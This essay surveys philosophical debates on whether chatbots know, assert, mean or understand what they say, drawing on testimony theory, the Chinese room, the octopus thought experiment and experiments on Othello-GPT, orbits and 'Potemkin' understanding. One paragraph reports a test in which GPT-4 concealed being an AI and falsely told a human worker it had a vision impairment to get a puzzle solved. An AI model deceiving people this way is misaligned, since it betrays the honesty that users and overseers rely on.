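The fact that people learn things from chatbots doesn't by itself show that chatbots know anything, because people also learn from objects that know nothing. A forester can learn a tree's age by counting the rings in its stump, and nobody concludes that the stump knew the age. People are more tempted to say that a chatbot knew something because it answers in sentences, and that difference may matter.

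### Informants and sources of information

The philosopher Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), distinguishes informants, who tell people that something is so, from sources of information, from which people can read it off, as the forester does with the rings. A person can be either. A woman who comes into the office with a dripping umbrella is a source of information, because her colleagues can see that it is raining, whether or not she wants them to. If she says "It's raining", she is an informant.

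Craig thinks people have a concept of knowledge because they need good informants. Someone who wants to find out whether a tiger is coming needs to pick out a person likely to be right, such as a man up a tree with a good view. Saying that the man knows is a way of recommending him as an informant. On this account, a thermometer's accuracy doesn't make it a candidate for knowledge, because people who recommend a thermometer are recommending an instrument rather than an informant.

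Craig also points out that informants and inquirers can work together towards a common purpose. A passer-by who is asked whether the chemist's is open may add that it closes for lunch in ten minutes. Tree rings can't do this, but a chatbot often does something like it, for example by mentioning a strike when asked about trains. In this respect a chatbot resembles an informant more than a thermometer does. Whether it shares a purpose with the user depends on whether it has goals and beliefs, so Craig's distinction can't settle that question.

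### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Even people may tell others things they don't know themselves. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) describes Stella, a schoolteacher who believes on religious grounds that the theory of evolution is false. But she accepts that the scientific evidence supports it, and thinks a teacher has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She reads good textbooks and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her.

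Lackey uses the case against the view that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Stella doesn't believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.
2. Nobody knows something without believing it, so Stella doesn't know this.
3. Her pupils come to know it by accepting what she tells them.
4. Therefore, a speaker's testimony can give hearers knowledge that the speaker lacks.

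Philosophers who think that knowledge doesn't require belief could reject the second step. But Stella is harder to credit with knowledge than Radford's Albert, because she has considered the claim and thinks it is false, while Albert only lacked confidence in the date he gave.

A more common reply is that the pupils' knowledge comes from the biologists who found out how humans evolved and wrote it down. Stella passed it on, much as a chain of devices that believe nothing can pass information along intact. On this reply, somebody in the chain must know, but it needn't be the last speaker.

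Peter Graham changed the case to meet this reply. Suppose a teacher like Stella finds a fossil on a school trip which proves that ancient humans once lived in the area. Nobody had discovered this before, and she doesn't believe it. She still tells her pupils what the fossil shows, and they seem to learn it from her, though no earlier person in the chain knew it. Defenders of the reply can say that she had excellent evidence and refused to draw the conclusion. That seems true, but they then concede that the knowledge first appears in the pupils.

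When a chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, we can naturally credit the knowledge to the people who wrote the text it learned from. This works less well for AlphaFold 2's predictions about proteins that nobody had measured. But a system can produce new information without knowing things, as a thermometer does when it reveals a temperature that nobody knew.

Stella's case also gives only limited support to the claim that machines can pass on knowledge they don't have. She is reliable because of other things she believes, such as which textbooks biologists trust and what her job requires. If a chatbot has no beliefs, something else, such as its training or a search tool, has to keep its statements accurate, and we need separate evidence that it does.

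### Taking someone's word for it

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, compares two people who tell a hearer that the main road into town is closed. One is an old friend who is usually right about such things, and the other is a new neighbour she knows nothing about. Reductionists about testimony hold that the hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. She has such reasons for the friend but not for the neighbour.

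On this view, trusting a person is quite like trusting a thermometer because of its record. The main difference is that a person can lie. Elizabeth Fricker, whose version of reductionism DuVall describes, says that the hearer should assess whether the speaker is both sincere and competent.

Richard Moran thinks this leaves out what is special about being told something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he argues that a speaker who tells someone that the road is closed assures her that it is, and takes responsibility for that being true. An assurance gives the hearer a reason to believe only because the speaker freely offers it as one, whereas a footprint is evidence that someone walked past whether or not anybody offers it as evidence. A man who talks in his sleep may reveal where he hid the money, but he hasn't told anyone where it is.

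If the friend was only repeating a rumour and the road is open, the hearer can complain that the friend let her down. It would be odd to resent a thermometer for being wrong, though its owner can complain to the shop.

Lackey objects that an assurance doesn't make a claim any more likely to be true. Someone who overhears the friend has the same grounds for believing that the road is closed, though the friend gave him no assurance. The objection suggests that Moran's account explains what speakers owe their hearers better than it explains how hearers come to know things. If so, a chatbot that can't give assurances may still be a source of knowledge, but its users can't hold it responsible when it is wrong.

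Responsibility can still have practical benefits. A friend who learns that the road has reopened may phone to say so, because she gave her word. A chatbot usually has no further contact with the user unless the user returns to the conversation.

DuVall concludes that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances, but that people aren't justified in believing a claim merely because a model produced it. Sensible people treat instruments in roughly the same way, relying on one only if it has a good track record on the kind of question they are asking. A customer who tested one of Liang and colleagues' approval-trained shop assistants only on products that had the desired feature would have thought it excellent, but would then have been misled about many products that lacked the feature.

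### Do chatbots assert anything?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. If chatbots don't assert anything, they can't tell anyone anything in Moran's sense.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives several reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots may have the function of producing true or informative sentences, since people use them largely because they are informative. People also hold different outputs to different standards. Invented events are fine in a short story, but an invented case is a serious fault when a user asks for a legal precedent. And chatbots explain and retract their claims, as human speakers do. These points support the view that a chatbot's role makes some of its outputs subject to the norms of assertion, whatever is going on inside it.

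A role can't be enough on its own, because a fuel gauge also has the function of giving correct readings. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, therefore add a second requirement. They accept that some models may have the function of describing things correctly after suitable post-training, but they argue that an asserter must also be open to sanctions from those it deals with. As Williams and Bayne explain, this involves three conditions:

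- Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may meet the first two, because users learn how far to trust them and human ratings shape their training. But a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report errors might meet them too. They think the thermometer still asserts nothing, because losing credibility isn't bad for it. It would probably have to be conscious or care about something for the loss to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

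Someone else might take responsibility instead. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. A police force that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines might similarly be responsible for what the system writes. This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developers haven't seen most of its answers and it isn't clear that anyone vouches for each one.

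Butlin and Viebahn also doubt that a chatbot can become an asserter by speaking for someone else. A spokesman who reads out a script only passes on his employer's assertion. But if he has to work out what his employer would say, he is making his own claims about the employer's views, so he needs whatever abilities assertion normally requires.

Williams and Bayne propose a middle position. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked what she did today seems to be doing part of what an older child does in asserting that she went to the zoo. Her understanding is limited, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. They call this proto-assertion, and think chatbots do it too, though with a different mix of abilities. Unlike the thermometer with a button, a chatbot can defend a claim and switch between stating facts and telling stories.

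This is a reasonable description of a chatbot's abilities, but it doesn't include the assurance Moran wanted. A parent can learn where a child went when she says "Zoo!", but would be silly to hold her responsible if it was really a farm. A user can likewise learn from a chatbot's proto-assertion without receiving an assurance from anyone.

### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. Their argument has two premises:

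1. A sentence that someone or something produces has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right kinds of intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.

It follows that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, and so can't be true or false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the point is general, because any string of letters could mean different things in different possible languages. On their view, Sita doesn't have to think about her intentions, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

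For the second premise, they argue that a model processes tokens without any information about what the words mean. For example, the letters "bat" get the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or cricket.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. Suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to her child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The doctor didn't mean to tell the nurse anything, but the nurse can fairly say that he followed the message. Similarly, someone who says "tennis bat" when she meant to say "tennis racket" has still used the word "bat".

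On Stone and Stojnić's view, what matters is which stored item led to the word, and whether a chain of earlier uses connects that item to the word's origin. Ants that happen to trace "bat" in the sand have no such connection to English, but a language model learned its words from people who used them. A model can also distinguish two words with the same spelling. Even if "racket" always starts with the same code, the model's activations for it can come to differ between a passage about tennis and one about noise.

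Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistics, a model trained on this language would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This is a good argument against the view that the weights alone determine what a model's words mean. It doesn't refute Stone and Stojnić, who hold that the two models' words would differ in meaning because the models learned them from different communities.

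The second premise is also open to some doubt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models (2024)* describes a test in which GPT-4 asked a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it shouldn't reveal that it was one, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. It seems to have chosen its words for their effect on the listener, which is at least similar to a communicative intention. But this is a single anecdote, and the testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning.

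The reply to the first premise therefore seems stronger, though Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by its sentences. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could be a true English sentence even if nobody had asserted it.

Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from chatbots. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer that mentions bats, will naturally take "bats" to refer to the animals. They call this "ersatz" meaning, because she is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe from which people can learn about the real world. Both accounts require the answers to be usually true when people read them in the ordinary way. A chatbot might meet this condition, and so be useful, without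 knowing anything. Its usefulness therefore doesn't show that it knows what people learn from it.

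## Understanding what one says

A receptionist who speaks no Finnish can write down a Finnish phone message by ear and read it aloud to a Finnish-speaking colleague. The colleague may learn something important from it, although the receptionist doesn't understand what she said. Many people suspect that chatbots, like the receptionist, never understand what they say.

The receptionist doesn't understand the language, but someone who understands it perfectly can still fail to understand why something is so. Suppose a baker tells his new assistant that the bread didn't rise because the water was too hot. The assistant understands the sentence, believes it, and on most accounts now knows that it is true. The baker also knows that very hot water kills yeast, so he can work out that lukewarm water would have been fine and that soda bread, which contains no yeast, would have risen anyway. The assistant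 can't work this out from what he heard.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) lists several philosophical accounts of understanding, based on knowing what would happen if things were different, being able to reason with the explanation, seeing how facts fit together, and finding one rule behind many cases. The baker meets all of these conditions to some extent. Roughly, then, to understand why something is so is to grasp how facts depend on one another in a way that lets one handle new cases.

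### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers can't understand language comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. The rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back, and identifies every symbol purely by its shape. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. The argument runs:

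1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. By following the rulebook, Searle runs the program.
3. Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

According to the systems reply, the first premise is false because Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

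Defenders of the systems reply say that Searle's head would then contain two systems. If someone asked the Chinese-speaking system about its favourite food, it would give an answer that Searle himself couldn't read. Searle found this absurd. He thought his English-speaking side knew that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other side knew only which squiggle follows which. He may be right that the Chinese-speaking side doesn't understand Chinese, but this no longer follows from the fact that he himself doesn't. He has to assume that following such rules can't amount to understanding, which is what the story was meant to show.

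People who hear the story must also judge a process they can hardly imagine. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one step per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce that token. An intuition about a man shuffling slips of paper is weak evidence about a process on that scale, even if speed does not matter to understanding.

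According to the robot reply, the room lacks a connection with the world. If engineers put the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, hamburgers could trigger its symbol for "hamburger", and the symbol could help it pick one up. Searle pointed out that this reply gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding, since it adds causal links to things outside. He also imagined himself inside the robot, receiving symbols from the camera and passing back symbols that moved the robot's legs. He wouldn't know where the symbols came from or what they did.

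The first of these answers is correct, though accepting it means granting that a computer with the right connections might understand. The systems reply applies again to the second, because the robot, rather than the man inside it, is supposed to understand Chinese.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) adapted this kind of argument to language models with a story that *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) retells. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on land taps the cable and learns to predict their replies with increasing accuracy. In Bender and Koller's version, the octopus then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages the small talk, but when the other writes that a bear is chasing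 her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it doesn't know what to suggest.

The octopus can't advise on the bear because it has read too little. A chatbot trained on many pages about bears and sticks can. But Bender and Koller's main claim is that no amount of text would be enough to learn meaning, because they think meaning connects words with something outside language. Millière and Buckner compare this to learning a language from a dictionary that explains each unknown word with other unknown words.

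Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply, much as Stone and Stojnić do, by appealing to the chain of earlier uses behind a word. They rely on Saul Kripke's view that such a chain connects a name to the person who first received it. Someone who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except a false story can still talk about him. A language model's words might refer in the same way, if the model belongs to the community whose words it uses.

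Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, which is a difficulty if a language model has no intentions. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because it ensures that the model continues past usage. Jessica Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough. Neither reply fully explains how a model could introduce a new name, for example for part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest that the model may have intentions if attributing them best explains what it does.

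Mandelkern and Linzen have a good answer to the claim that a chatbot's words are meaningless. But the slips of paper in Searle's Chinese room also contain meaningful Chinese, which he never denied. A model's words could refer to bears even if the model understood them no better than the receptionist understood Finnish.

Gomes and Shyam address the octopus's knowledge more directly, arguing that people usually learn about the world by building on what others already know, and that text preserves much of this knowledge. Historians know from texts that Julius Caesar was stabbed, though none of them living today has met him. The comparison is imperfect, because historians have met other people and seen knives, whereas a model trained only on text has never perceived anything. Still, someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue, which suggests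 that text could teach the octopus at least how things on land are related.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think training can supply the missing connection. They accept that predicting text may not give a model's states the function of representing the world, but argue that post-training can, when it favours states that help produce factually accurate answers. Suppose the islander signals whether the octopus's advice worked, and the octopus keeps the habits that led to success. Some of its states would then have been useful because they tracked coconuts and sticks, not just the words for them. But raters who approve a convincing answer without checking it are like an islander who signals success before trying the advice.

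### Cameras and tools

Many models now take images as well as text, and some operate software or robots. This is like giving the octopus a periscope and a long mechanical arm. It could match the word "coconut" to what it sees, throw one, and see that it had aimed too low. Bender and Koller denied that the octopus could learn meaning because it received only words, and that reason would no longer apply.

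Searle would object that the periscope only sends more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. On their view, even a model with a camera must have been trained in a way that selects states for representing the world accurately.

Perceiving a scene also doesn't guarantee understanding why things happen in it. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested models, including GPT-4o, on questions about moving and colliding objects, along with simpler questions that checked whether they had perceived the scene. In one group of tests, models that passed all the simpler questions did little better on the main question, and sometimes did worse. In another, better perception or prediction didn't reliably help models answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

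### A board and an orbit

Othello-GPT is the best-known evidence that a network can learn how something works by predicting sequences. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the researchers never gave it the rules of Othello or a picture of the board, and that there are far too many possible games for it to memorise. A probe could nevertheless read the state of the board from its activations with few errors. The network was also using this information, because when researchers altered the activations so that a square appeared to have changed colour, its predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board.

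But the network may not have one consistent method for tracking the board. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that it relies on many separate, sometimes conflicting rules. There is also no evidence that it uses its representation of the board to look several moves ahead, as a player planning a win would.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test. They trained networks on 20 million Othello games, then trained each one further on small sets of positions with random labels. Different orders of moves that led to the same board always got the same label. A network that represents the game as boards should extend this pattern to new examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70, no better than one that had not been trained on the games, which scored 0.71.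 When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

Another of their results is more favourable. They trained transformers to identify which colour had more pieces, a task that was not part of the original training. The transformer that had already learned from games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one that had not. So its knowledge of the game carried over to a new question about the board, even if that knowledge wasn't organised around boards in the way the first test required.

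In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, from the discovery that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much else:

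F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had made Newton's step in addition to Kepler's.

They trained it further to predict forces, giving it the true values for 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. On five samples, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The program found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

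A small planet's mass makes almost no difference to its orbit, so the network may have been unable to learn the masses from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving it two true forces from each system in the test. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter, and the network still did badly.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network therefore had to learn from scratch that neighbouring intervals are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to find Newton's law.

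Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates and varied how much of the orbit each network had access to. The table shows how accurately a probe could recover each kind of quantity from the activations, where 1 is perfect.

| The network sees | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| the last 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| the last 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

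The network with the short view had, in effect, learned Newton's method, and the one with the long view had learned Kepler's. This shows that such networks can learn about forces, though the researchers helped a good deal. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity but not to fit an ellipse, so a network that sees only two has to calculate something like the force. The network with the long view predicted orbits more accurately, so good prediction is a poor sign that a network has found the underlying law.

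These networks learned only about orbits. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the path of a planet and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. The models mostly filled these in badly, although their training text presumably included Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems.

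In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested newer models on invented physics, where remembering a textbook doesn't help. In one world, force is proportional to velocity, so things stop as soon as nobody pushes them. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer each world's rules from descriptions in everyday language, state them precisely and use them to predict new situations. Each model made five attempts per world. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in that world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in the more complicated Decay World.

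In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When they reviewed their own work, they missed errors in earlier steps at least two-thirds of the time. This is a small study by one researcher, language models did most of the grading, and more capable models have come out since. Even so, the passes are hard to explain as recall, and the pattern of errors suggests that the models had grasped part of how the invented world worked.

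### Defining a concept and misapplying it

People usually infer that someone understands a concept if she can define it well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) argues that this inference is safe when made about people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and her own haikus wrong. If a model can give the right definition and still make mistakes that no student would, an exam designed for students may not show whether it understands.

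They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But when a model had given a correct definition, it still

- misjudged whether something was an example of the concept about 27 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50,
- failed 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and
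- failed 40 per cent of the time to edit something so that it became, or stopped being, an example.

GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

It is hard to imagine a person doing this, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks. Many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss some cases of it in internet forum posts, one source of the examples. Rhyme may also be hard for a model because it works with tokens and has no access to the sound of the words.

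The models also varied in consistency. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge their own examples, GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, did so under 2 per cent of the time. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a broader test in which models answered and graded their own questions, so the reasoning training didn't simply remove the problem.

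Later studies have found similar gaps, but not everywhere. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could state what a person in a story knew, and whether they could use that information to predict and judge the person's actions. On one set of stories, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower at using the information than at stating it. On another, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model was better at using the information than at stating it. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which studied agents in Minecraft, concludes that the gap in applying knowledge is shrinking rapidly in the best models. It found that working out which questions to investigate was becoming the larger problem.

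*TempoBench* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models understand why something happened. Leading models got 75.3 to 96.0 per cent of the steps right when following the rules of an artificial system forward, but they were worse at identifying what an outcome had depended on. Models without extended reasoning found about 94 per cent of the relevant factors, but only about 48 per cent of the factors they named were relevant. Models with extended reasoning named fewer irrelevant factors but missed about half of the relevant ones.

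### A difference of kind or of degree?

People understand why something is so to different degrees. A mechanic understands better than a car's owner why it won't start, and an engineer may understand better still. It is therefore natural to think that a model understands orbits, or bread, to the extent that its success carries over to new cases. By this standard, Zhang's results are evidence of partial understanding, and the progress in Minecraft is evidence that understanding is growing. Someone who holds this view would next test the model on cases less like its training data. If its success rate fell sharply whenever the numbers or the setting changed, she would conclude that it had understood little.

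Searle held that understanding a language differs in kind from processing symbols. No performance could have changed his mind, since the Chinese room already performs perfectly. He thought understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. Evidence for his view would have to show which powers these are and that a computer can't have them. Searle didn't identify them, so it is hard to say what discovery about a language model would count for or against him.

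On a different view, whether a system understands depends on how it gets its answers. Liu and colleagues think that their more accurate network only fitted curves, while the one that calculated forces had something closer to scientific understanding. They conjecture that only a network of the second kind could cope with situations very unlike those it was trained on. If they are right, the two views will usually agree about which systems understand, because the better method will also work in more new situations. The views would disagree about a system that handled every new case using thousands of unrelated shortcuts. Block's table of conversations is an extreme example, which would succeed in every conversation of up to an hour and fail completely after that.

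Queloz and Beckmann think that language models contain both sound methods and shortcuts. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors, some careful and some careless. The jury still delivers a single verdict. A model may therefore reach a right answer through a combination of shortcuts, or give a wrong one because shortcuts overrode a sound method. Millière and Buckner describe evidence of this in logic problems, where a model's stored beliefs about the world can override its general method for drawing conclusions. This may also explain why some models slipped back into ordinary physics in Decay World.

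Queloz and Beckmann hold that a model understands something if it reliably uses sound internal methods when they are needed and those methods control what it says. They look for the kind of evidence researchers found in Othello-GPT, where altering an internal state changed the model's moves in the right way. They also explain why success on tests isn't enough for a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. Two models could score 95 per cent on a test of diagnosis, one by following how diseases cause symptoms and the other by recognising familiar phrases in the case notes. The doctor has asked for help because her patient doesn't fit the familiar cases, which is where the second model is most likely to be wrong.
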